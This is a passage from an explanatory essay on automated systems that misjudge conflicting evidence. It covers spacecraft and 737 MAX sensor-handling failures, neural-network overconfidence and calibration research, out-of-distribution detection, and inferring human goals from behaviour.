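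JAXA set three rules for its later satellites. The software must not keep rejecting the star tracker for long periods. If tracker data are unavailable, the software must use direct measurements, such as sun sensor readings or solar panel output, to check whether the satellite's attitude is wrong. Operators may send new control settings only if someone has verified them before launch or tested them in a simulator. JAXA also separated the jobs of project manager and lead scientist, because it found that the project had set detailed requirements for good observations but few for safety.

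### Schiaparelli, 2016

The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the findings of an independent inquiry board. Schiaparelli also calculated its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings, but it had no star tracker to correct the result during the descent.

According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour. The lander swung back and forth beneath it about 2.5 times per second, and its rotation rate exceeded the maximum the sensor could measure. The software treated that maximum as the actual rate, although a maximum reading shows only that the true rate is at least that high. It kept adding up this rate while the sensor's warning flag stayed on, which lasted about one second according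 to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). During that second the lander swung both ways, but the software counted all the rotation in one direction. As a result, its attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, which would mean the lander was almost upside down.

The engineers had believed the flag would stay on for only 15 milliseconds. An error accumulating at the same rate for that time would have reached about 2.5 degrees, and Tolker-Nielsen says the landing would then probably have succeeded. The project never measured the flag's real duration when it accepted the sensor.

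The radar altimeter worked correctly. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis, and the software converted this to altitude with the formula

altitude = distance × cos(angle from vertical)

For a lander hanging upright, the cosine is close to 1, but the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97. For example, a distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres. The software therefore calculated that the lander was far below the surface of Mars.

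#### How a correct radar reading led to a crash

The software correctly detected that the radar disagreed with its own estimate. The designers had considered only one cause for such a disagreement, a fault in the radar, but they also knew that the lander could not land without it. They therefore programmed the software to start using the radar anyway once the check had failed for more than five seconds. The software accepted a correct radar measurement, but the lander still crashed because the software interpreted that measurement using an incorrect attitude.

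The negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute, so the software released it. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. They were supposed to stop when the lander's energy, calculated from height and speed, fell below a limit. The large negative altitude made the calculated energy negative, so the software switched them off as soon as it could. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

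The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not upside down, because an upside-down lander's radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echoes from the ground. The estimated altitude was negative, which is impossible, so checking its sign would have exposed the problem. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the board thought the lander could have used the radar to work out its tilt and might still have landed safely.

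The software released the parachute 86 seconds after triggering its deployment and only 30 seconds after switching on the radar. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody on the ground could have intervened.

The designers had not planned for saturation because their parachute model left out the way a parachute's open area pulsates at supersonic speeds. The board concluded that this pulsation was enough to explain the swinging. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran simulations with a more detailed model, the sensor saturated in a substantial number of them. ESA's simulations before the flight had varied many quantities at random, but none included the pulsation.

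The board recommended that the next mission's software check whether its estimated attitude, altitude and acceleration are physically possible. For example, altitude can't be negative and can't fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The board also asked for backup modes that could attempt a landing with some information missing, because detecting an error helps little if the lander has no other way to land. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the recommendations largely matched plans that ESA and its contractors had already made. According to the report, a shortage of money led to the decision to remove backup electronics, and pressure to meet the launch date then encouraged shortcuts in fault handling.

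### HAKUTO-R Mission 1, 2023

HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, began its descent to the Moon from about 100 kilometres at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023. As it passed over a 3-kilometre cliff at the rim of a crater, the measured altitude rose sharply. The measurement was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified it as a sensor fault and blocked the altimeter's data from then on. ispace says it included this filter to keep the lander flying steadily if the altimeter failed.

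The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. ispace doesn't explain why the final error was larger than the height of the cliff. Other errors may have built up after the software stopped using the altimeter, since it no longer had readings to correct them. At less than 1 metre per second, the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander ran out of fuel first and is thought to have fallen to the surface.

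ispace's account doesn't mention a separate source of altitude that could have overruled the filter. There was still some evidence that the estimate was wrong, because the lander kept descending after its estimated altitude had reached zero. A rule that looked for this contradiction could have let the altimeter back in, though perhaps too late to save the lander. ispace doesn't say when the lander crossed the cliff, but the whole descent lasted about an hour, and the flight appeared normal until about 01:43, the scheduled landing time.

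ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. This was a form of distribution shift, since the filter's limit may have suited the terrain in the simulations but did not suit the terrain the lander crossed. The change also made an error in the expected terrain more likely, which should have made designers less willing to blame the altimeter for a large residual.

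The company, ispace, said it would revise the software and simulate a wider range of conditions for its next two missions. This account is the company's own and gives few figures, so it is weaker evidence than the more detailed reports on Hitomi and Schiaparelli. However, ispace plainly admits in it that the software rejected a correct measurement.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the engine housings made it easier than certification rules allowed to pull the nose up further just before a stall. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack became high by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

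MCAS did not predict the angle of attack, so it had nothing to compare with the sensor reading. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review, found that a false high reading from a single sensor activated MCAS in both accidents.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft's faulty sensor was a replacement that had come out of an earlier repair miscalibrated. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) puts that crash about six minutes after take-off, and HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports 157 deaths.

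The pilots could counter MCAS with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset the software. If the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up until the crew could no longer counter them with the elevator, the control surface pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose.

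#### What the other sensor could have shown

Comparing the two sensors would have given strong evidence of whether the aircraft was near a stall. Suppose, for illustration, that an airliner comes close to a stall on one flight in 100,000, and that each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. If one sensor reads high, a real approach to a stall and a faulty sensor are about equally likely. If the other sensor reads normal, a real approach to a stall would require that sensor to be faulty at the same time, so the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that the aircraft is not close to a stall.

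The aircraft could warn the pilots that its two sensors disagreed, but only if the airline had chosen an optional display of the angle. Boeing had intended the warning to be standard.

The crews had minutes before impact, but the system's commands came only seconds apart. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew did not understand the series of events the malfunction set off or know how to resolve it.

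There was more time to act before the flight and between the two accidents. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) notes that the Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but the crew reported the defect incompletely and nobody fixed it. Nine days after the first accident, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own. This left the pilots as the main protection while Boeing worked on the software, and the second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after evidence linked the two accidents.

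#### What Boeing changed

Boeing rewrote the software to make MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* reports that MCAS ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must leave the pilots enough control to raise the nose. Boeing also made the sensor disagreement warning standard and added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and stops false commands to the stabiliser. The sensor's repair manual now requires a final independent check of the sensor's calibration.

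Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. This is acceptable for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. Leeham News says that a pilot who knows about the unusual handling near a stall can fly the aircraft perfectly well.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This removes some of the burden that Bainbridge had warned against placing on human operators. The FAA had originally certified the aircraft, so it was partly reviewing its own work. However, the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* from EASA, the European regulator, also identifies MCAS as the main contributing cause of both accidents. EASA extended its review to the whole flight control system.

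### Why no fixed rule is safe

Designers probably could not have avoided all of these failures by always preferring measurements or always preferring the model. The table estimates what each policy would have done. MCAS had no prediction of its own, so for the 737 MAX "the model" means a simple assumption that the aircraft is not close to a stall.

| Case | Always follow the measurement | Always follow the model |
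|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | The star tracker probably corrects the bias | Break-up, as happened |
| Schiaparelli | Crash, as happened, because the software used both the saturated gyroscope and the radar | Crash, because the attitude estimate was wrong and landing required the radar |
| HAKUTO-R Mission 1 | The altimeter corrects the altitude | Crash, as happened |
| 737 MAX | Crashes, as happened | No false nose-down commands, but no help in a real approach to a stall |

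Trusting the measurement over the software's own estimate would probably have helped Hitomi and HAKUTO-R, but trusting a faulty measurement brought down the two airliners. Schiaparelli would have crashed under either policy, because one of its measurements was wrong and the software needed a correct attitude to use the one that was right.

These few cases are all failures. Investigators rarely write reports about a gate that rejected a broken sensor's readings as intended, so the cases can't show how often such rules do harm or whether they do more harm than good. But they do show that each policy can destroy a vehicle when a fault occurs that its designers did not expect.

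A time limit on rejection, like the one JAXA adopted, is better than always preferring one source. But as with the residual tests for Kalman filters, a long run of rejected readings doesn't show whether the sensor or the estimate is wrong. Accepting every reading after a fixed delay would have helped Hitomi, but Schiaparelli's software did much the same with its radar after five seconds, and the lander crashed. When the limit expires, the software should check other evidence instead of automatically switching to the other source.

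Evidence used to check a doubtful source has to be independent of that source. Hitomi's calculated Sun direction came from the estimate in doubt, and Air France 447's stall warning depended on the faulty speed readings. A direct measurement of sunlight, a second angle sensor or a basic physical limit would have been more useful in these cases than another calculation from the same estimate.

If the doubt remains, the safest action depends on what the vehicle can do without the disputed information. An airliner can switch off MCAS, and a satellite can usually turn its panels to the Sun and wait for instructions. A lander close to the ground has to keep descending, so its designers need to prepare another way to land and test it before launch. A fallback with untested settings can itself be dangerous, as Hitomi's thrusters showed.

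## Neural networks that are confident on unfamiliar inputs, 2015 to 2026

The software on Hitomi and the ispace lander predicted its own measurements, so a residual was available to expose the error. An image classifier usually has no such check, because nobody supplies the correct label while the system is in use. Its main warning sign is the probability it gives each label. By the mid-2010s, engineers were using neural networks, functions with very large numbers of parameters learned from examples, in driving and medical diagnosis. Researchers found that these networks could assign a label a probability close to 100% on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

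### How scores become probabilities

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) / (sum of exp(score) over all classes)

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives each class 50%, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class.

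The softmax formula does not measure how far an input is from the training data. Its probabilities have to sum to 1, so a classifier whose only classes are "cat" and "dog" must divide 100% between them even if the input is a chest X-ray. If the X-ray happens to produce a much higher score for "cat" than for "dog", the classifier will be very confident that it is a cat. Bayesian updating has the same limitation, because it must divide 100% among the hypotheses it is given even if all of them are wrong.

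### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can be highly confident on inputs far from any they were trained on. These networks repeatedly apply the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

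The simplest case is a network with two classes and no bias terms, which are constants added at each layer. Multiplying the input by 5 then multiplies every layer's output by 5, because max(0, 5t) = 5 × max(0, t). For example, suppose an input produces a score gap of 2 and therefore a confidence of 88%. Multiplying that input by 5 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, even though the new input may be far from any training example.

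The result also holds for real networks, which have bias terms. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the leading class's score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have scores that change identically within a region. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

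Dividing all the scores by a constant only means that the input must be larger before the network becomes overconfident. If the constant were 5, the input in the example would have to be multiplied by 25 instead of 5 to reach 99.995%. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the confidence here is high. The problem comes from the architecture. A radial basis function network, an older design, avoids it because each score fades to zero as the input moves away from the training examples, leaving the classes with nearly equal probabilities.

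The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. However, researchers have often observed high confidence on unfamiliar images too. Hein and colleagues reduced this confidence by making half of each training batch noise images and penalising confidence on them. In a stronger version, the training procedure searched near each noise image for the variation that produced the most confidence, and penalised confidence on that variation. The networks also became less confident on images from unrelated datasets, with about the same accuracy on the original task. But the designer has to choose the noise, and nothing guarantees low confidence on unfamiliar inputs that are very different from it.

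### Calibration on familiar data

Networks can also be overconfident on familiar inputs. A 2005 study found that the small networks of the time were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this was no longer true of the larger networks that had replaced them.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how much a network's confidence differs from its accuracy. Predictions are sorted by confidence into bins, usually 15. The ECE is the average difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 51 right, and makes 40 at 70% confidence and gets 28 right. The differences are 10 points and 0 points, so the ECE is 6 points.

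A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If it ignored its input and always returned the overall frequency of each class, its ECE would be zero on data with those frequencies.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 5-layer network of an older design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85 percentage points. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53 points. ECE was between 4 and 10 points across most of the image and text datasets that Guo and colleagues tested. It tended to be higher in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

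They attribute the overconfidence to training, which keeps rewarding confidence after a network has learned to classify nearly all the training examples correctly. The network can then reduce the training loss only by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 100%. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse by the standard measure, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

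#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy tested and worked best in most of the image tests. It divides every score by a single number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With two classes and T = 2, a score gap of 2 becomes 1, and the confidence falls from 88% to 73%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label and the accuracy do not change. The designer chooses the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples held back from training.

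For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53 to 1.26 points. More flexible corrections were often worse. One that recombined all 100 scores had so many parameters that it overfitted the held-back examples and raised the ECE to 25.49 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a network after training.

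Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-back and test data all came from the same distribution. Their results therefore don't show whether a temperature chosen before deployment is still suitable after the distribution shifts.

### Calibration after a shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, then distorted the test images without changing the correct labels. They used 16 types of distortion, such as blur and added noise, at five levels of intensity. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted images, in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the cases met or exceeded.

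| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

(Dropout here means running the same network many times with different parts randomly switched off and averaging the results.)

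Temperature scaling helped, but much less than it had on familiar data, where Guo and colleagues had reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10 to below 1 point. A two-class example suggests why. Suppose a network is 95% confident on clear images and right 90% of the time. A temperature of 1.34 corrects this. On blurred images, the same network is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time. That temperature lowers its confidence to 84%, still far too high. The right temperature for the blurred images would be about 5.4, but the designer would need labelled blurred images to find it.

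Temperature scaling can also make probabilities slightly worse, as Ovadia and colleagues found with a network that predicted whether users would click on online advertisements. They used a dataset of 37 million advertisements and simulated a shift by randomly replacing some of the input categories.

No method kept its calibration as the shift increased, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually predict good calibration on shifted data. Most methods gave confident answers when a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters, which belonged to none of its known classes. In another test, networks trained to recognise 10 classes of bacteria from their DNA received a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even the best method got fewer than 65% of its predictions right when it was at least 90% confident.

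### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

The ensembles in the table use the method from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The designer trains several networks, five by default, on the same data, each with its own random starting parameters and order of examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' predicted probabilities.

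Suppose three of the five networks in an ensemble assign a 99% probability to "cat" on an unfamiliar image, and the other two assign 99% to "dog". The average for "cat" is about 60%, so the ensemble is much less confident than any of its members. But if all five assign 99% to "cat", the average is 99% whether or not they are right, a weakness Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated.

Ensembles did best in most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, and five networks provided most of the benefit of larger ensembles. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found evidence against attributing the success of ensembles to disagreement between their networks. Networks in an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images, but each network was also less certain on those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks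 were equally uncertain, the disagreement was nearly the same. They also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's calibration and accuracy under shift if it performed as well on familiar data.

Ovadia and colleagues had tried something similar by doubling the width of their networks, and found no improvement under medium or strong shifts. The two results may be compatible, since a wider network may not perform as well as an ensemble on familiar data. Either way, an ensemble is a convenient way to get better probabilities, though it takes several times as much computation, and disagreement among its members is not an independent sign that an input is unfamiliar.

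#### Why a Bayesian network can do worse

A Bayesian neural network seems a more principled choice. It averages the predictions of many networks whose weights are drawn from the posterior distribution. These networks should disagree on inputs far from the training data, which should lower the confidence of the average.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues examined networks whose posteriors had been computed unusually accurately with a slow sampling method. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

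Their explanation starts with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights that multiply it have no effect on any training prediction. The training data therefore provide no information about those weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each network drawn from the posterior has random weights for the corner pixels, and these weights are harmless until those pixels become brighter.

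Suppose 100 pixels near the border are always black in training and the prior gives each of their weights a standard deviation of 1. If noise raises all 100 pixels to 0.5, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5 to the input of each unit in the next layer. This could easily swamp the digit's own contribution. Averaging over many such networks doesn't cancel the disturbance, because their later layers are nonlinear.

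Conventional training avoids this almost by accident, because it uses a single set of weights and usually includes a penalty that pushes unused weights towards zero. The network therefore ignores the corner pixels even when they light up. The problem affects any combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data, not only single pixels. Izmailov and colleagues reduced it with a prior that keeps the weights for such combinations close to zero. Many approximations to Bayesian inference that need less computation do not have the problem.

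This is the reverse of Berk's result, in which the posterior concentrates on a false hypothesis. Here, the model contains a good set of weights, which conventional training finds, but the posterior remains too spread out in directions that the training data did not constrain. The experiments show that a carefully computed posterior gives no protection against shift, but they measured accuracy, so they don't show that Bayesian networks are also more overconfident under shift.

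### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a network's confidence can't be trusted on unfamiliar inputs, a separate test could try to recognise those inputs and set them aside. This is called out-of-distribution detection. Each method gives every input a novelty score, and researchers usually measure how well the scores work with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

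The simplest method for detecting unfamiliar inputs flags those on which the network has low confidence. It needs no extra training, but it misses every unfamiliar input on which the network is confident. A variant called the energy score uses the overall size of the network's raw scores, which softmax discards when it converts them to probabilities. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as raw scores of 12 and 10, but different energies.

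Another detector uses features, the list of numbers into which a network's last layers compress each image. It finds the centre of each class's features and computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new input's features to the nearest centre. Like BayesFlow's check on summary statistics, it misses any difference lost in the compression.

#### Why density models fail

A third method, seemingly the most direct, trains a separate model to estimate the probability density of inputs and flags those with low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that density alone could not identify the training data. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

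*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports a similar case, in which a density model trained on small pictures of clothing had an AUROC of 0.998 for detecting house numbers but 0.165 for detecting handwritten digits. When a digit was paired with a clothing image, the model assigned the digit the higher likelihood about five times out of six, so reversing its scores would have improved its detection of digits.

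Even a perfect density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, because the inputs with the highest density are not always typical. Suppose an image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and each value in the training data is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most likely image is the one in which every value is 0, but images close to it would almost never appear in the training data. If smoother foreign images have values that vary around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log density of each value is higher by 0.375 on average, or 1,152 over the whole image. The model correctly gives these images far higher density, so a detector that looks for low density accepts all of them.

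Real images are not made of independent values, but *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* concluded that the models it tested seemed to capture low-level statistics more than the content of the images. Estimation error adds to the problem. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that density models are built from the same kind of neural network as classifiers, so there is little reason to trust their output on unfamiliar inputs more than a classifier's.

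Researchers have proposed many corrections, such as comparing the density with that of a second model or adjusting for how complex an image is. Some of these work on certain unfamiliar inputs but fail on others. In the clothing test, a method based on a ratio of likelihoods raised the AUROC for digits from 0.165 to 0.864 but lowered it for house numbers from 0.998 to 0.546. An adjustment for complexity scored 0.932 on digits and 0.490 on random noise. One method scored above 0.96 on all eight foreign datasets in the comparison, so it is possible to avoid these failures on a given set of tests.

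#### What the impossibility results prove

No detector can work against every kind of foreign data. For any detector, the foreign data could consist only of familiar inputs whose novelty scores fall below the detector's median. This is a distribution shift, since half of the usual inputs are missing. But a random foreign input would score higher than a random familiar one only a quarter of the time, so the AUROC would be 0.25. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath showed more generally in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign data matter.

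Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a detector can learn its task from familiar data alone. They found a necessary condition for such learning and proved that it is impossible in several scenarios. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. If the same input could come from either, no amount of training data lets a detector always classify it correctly.

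These theorems do not show that a detector will fail in a particular application. Fang and colleagues note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, and give theoretical support for several existing methods. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that some of the negative results become positive under a weaker requirement that lets the amount of training data needed differ from one problem to another. In practice, a designer has to state which foreign inputs a detector should catch and test it on those, because a high AUROC on images of house numbers is not evidence that it will catch an unfamiliar disease.

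### New varieties of known classes

In most detection tests, the unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the known classes. In practice, a classifier may more often encounter a new variety of a known class, such as a newly catalogued species from a familiar order of insects. One of the known classes is still the correct answer, but the training data contained no example of that species.

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested image classifiers on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories. In their largest test, they trained networks on 383 subtypes to sort images into 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi. They then tested the networks on new images of those subtypes and on 3,872 subtypes absent from the training data. From the familiar to the unfamiliar subtypes, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used design, fell from 91.0% to 60.7%,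 but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. All five designs they tested showed the same pattern, including two from the 2020s. The effect was smaller in a dataset of plant and animal species, where ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 63.6%.

Distorted images caused less overconfidence than unseen subtypes did. For each dataset, Su and colleagues found the level of distortion that reduced ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. The distortions lowered its confidence by 17.3 points on average, and the unseen subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar fungus looks more like an ordinary input than a blurred or noisy image does. Tests on distorted images alone, like most of those by Ovadia and colleagues, may therefore make a classifier look safer than it is.

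The standard remedies gave limited help. Temperature scaling reduced ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points when the temperature was chosen on seen subtypes. A temperature chosen on the unseen subtypes would have removed most of the calibration error, but choosing it requires knowing which inputs are unseen. Rescaling also can't correct the ranking of predictions by confidence. High confidence was a weaker sign that a prediction was right on unseen subtypes than on seen ones, so a system that abstains below a set confidence would make many more errors for the same number of answers.

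Detection worked little better, with an AUROC of 0.72 for low confidence, 0.71 for the energy score, and 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, for the distance method. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of images from seen subtypes, low confidence caught at most 16% of the unseen ones in any dataset. The networks had learned only the broad categories, which didn't require preserving differences between one fungus and another, so the features of an unseen fungus looked like those of the seen ones.

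The degree of overconfidence depended on how varied the training data were. Models were most overconfident on new subtypes of categories that had few subtypes in training, while they stayed well calibrated on dogs, which had 117. In a controlled test with the same number of images per category, increasing the number of subtypes from one to four reduced the rise in expected calibration error from 31 to 23 points. Designers can act on this before deployment by collecting images of more subtypes instead of more images of the same subtypes.

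Starting from a network already trained on a broader set of labels also helped, reducing the rise in ECE from 19.2 to 12.8 points and raising the distance method's AUROC from 0.45 to 0.75. The main experiments used networks trained from scratch, so the problem is probably less severe than they suggest for systems built on large pretrained models. Su and colleagues tested such models only in this one comparison and left open whether language models behave the same way.

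### Confidence in language models

A language model also uses softmax, but its classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. This makes its probabilities harder to interpret. If a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", neither figure is the probability that the answer is Paris. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because each answer can be a single letter, so researchers can compute an ECE as they would for an image classifier.

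OpenAI measured the calibration of GPT-4 in 2023 and found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions after its initial training on text, but less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. This shows that calibration can change between two stages of training, and that a figure for one version of a model may not apply to the next. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is not a measurement of current models.

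A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 90% sure." It generates this statement like any other text, so the number may not match its token probabilities or its accuracy. If it writes "90% sure" on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, its stated confidence is 20 points too high.

Operators can check either kind of confidence on questions with known answers, but the questions have to resemble those the model will meet in use. In an earlier study of text classifiers, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to sort newsgroup posts by topic, then tested them on posts whose topics were not among the possible answers. Temperature scaling hardly increased the networks' uncertainty on these posts, and only ensembles were consistently less certain about them. A model's calibration on an exam is therefore weak evidence of how reliable its confidence will be when it diagnoses a fault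 in a company's own software. To find that out, operators have to measure calibration on that work and repeat the measurement as the work changes.

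## Machines with a wrong model of the people they serve, 2016 to 2026

Some automated systems have to predict what people will do or want, as well as instrument readings. A drone in a shared room predicts where someone will walk, and a household robot predicts how its owner wants a cup carried. A person can contradict the system's model by stepping somewhere unexpected, correcting the system or ordering it to stop. A system that dismisses these actions as noise makes the same mistake as the ispace lander, which wrongly dismissed its altimeter readings.

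### Inferring goals from behaviour

People find it hard to write down everything they want from a machine, so researchers have tried to make machines infer the goal by observing people, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the task as inferring a reward function, which scores how well things are going for someone, from the behaviour it produces.

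The machine needs a rule that connects goals to actions. If it assumed that people always choose the best action, a single slip would rule out their true goal. The usual rule is noisy rationality, which makes better actions more likely:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value measures how well the action serves a given goal, and β sets how closely the machine expects the person to follow that goal. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 100%. This is the softmax formula again, with β times the value as the score. (Some papers define β the other way round, so that a high value means a more random person.)

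Suppose a person has two options and one is better by 1. At β = 5, the predicted probability that the person chooses the worse option is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. At β = 0.2, it is 0.45. The worked figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

The machine then uses Bayes' rule to compare goals. If an action is better by 1 under one goal and worse by 1 under another, seeing a person choose it once shifts the odds between the goals by a factor of 0.9933/0.0067, or about 148, at β = 5. At β = 0.2, the factor is only about 1.2. A machine that assumes people are very rational therefore draws strong conclusions from a single action.

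Some actions reveal little about a person's goal even when the person is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal, a machine that sees the person take one of them will remain less than 100% confident in the true goal, however high β is. Suppose the true goal has one best action, which is also one of three best actions for the other goal. With equal priors, the machine's belief in the true goal reaches only 75%.

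### When people do not fit the formula

Steinhardt and Evans warned in 2017 that a machine can infer the wrong goal because its model of what a person knows, can do or plans to do is wrong. One of their examples is a person who goes to a café for a drink without knowing that it has closed. A system whose hypotheses all assume the person knew would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. If the trip is worth 1 more than staying at home to someone who wants a walk, and 1 less to someone who wants a drink and knows the café is closed, the odds in favour of the walk are again 148 to 1 at β = 5.

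A system that watches someone repeatedly forget and reset their passwords might infer that they intend to keep resetting them. If it overestimates what a person can do, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to do things they can't do.

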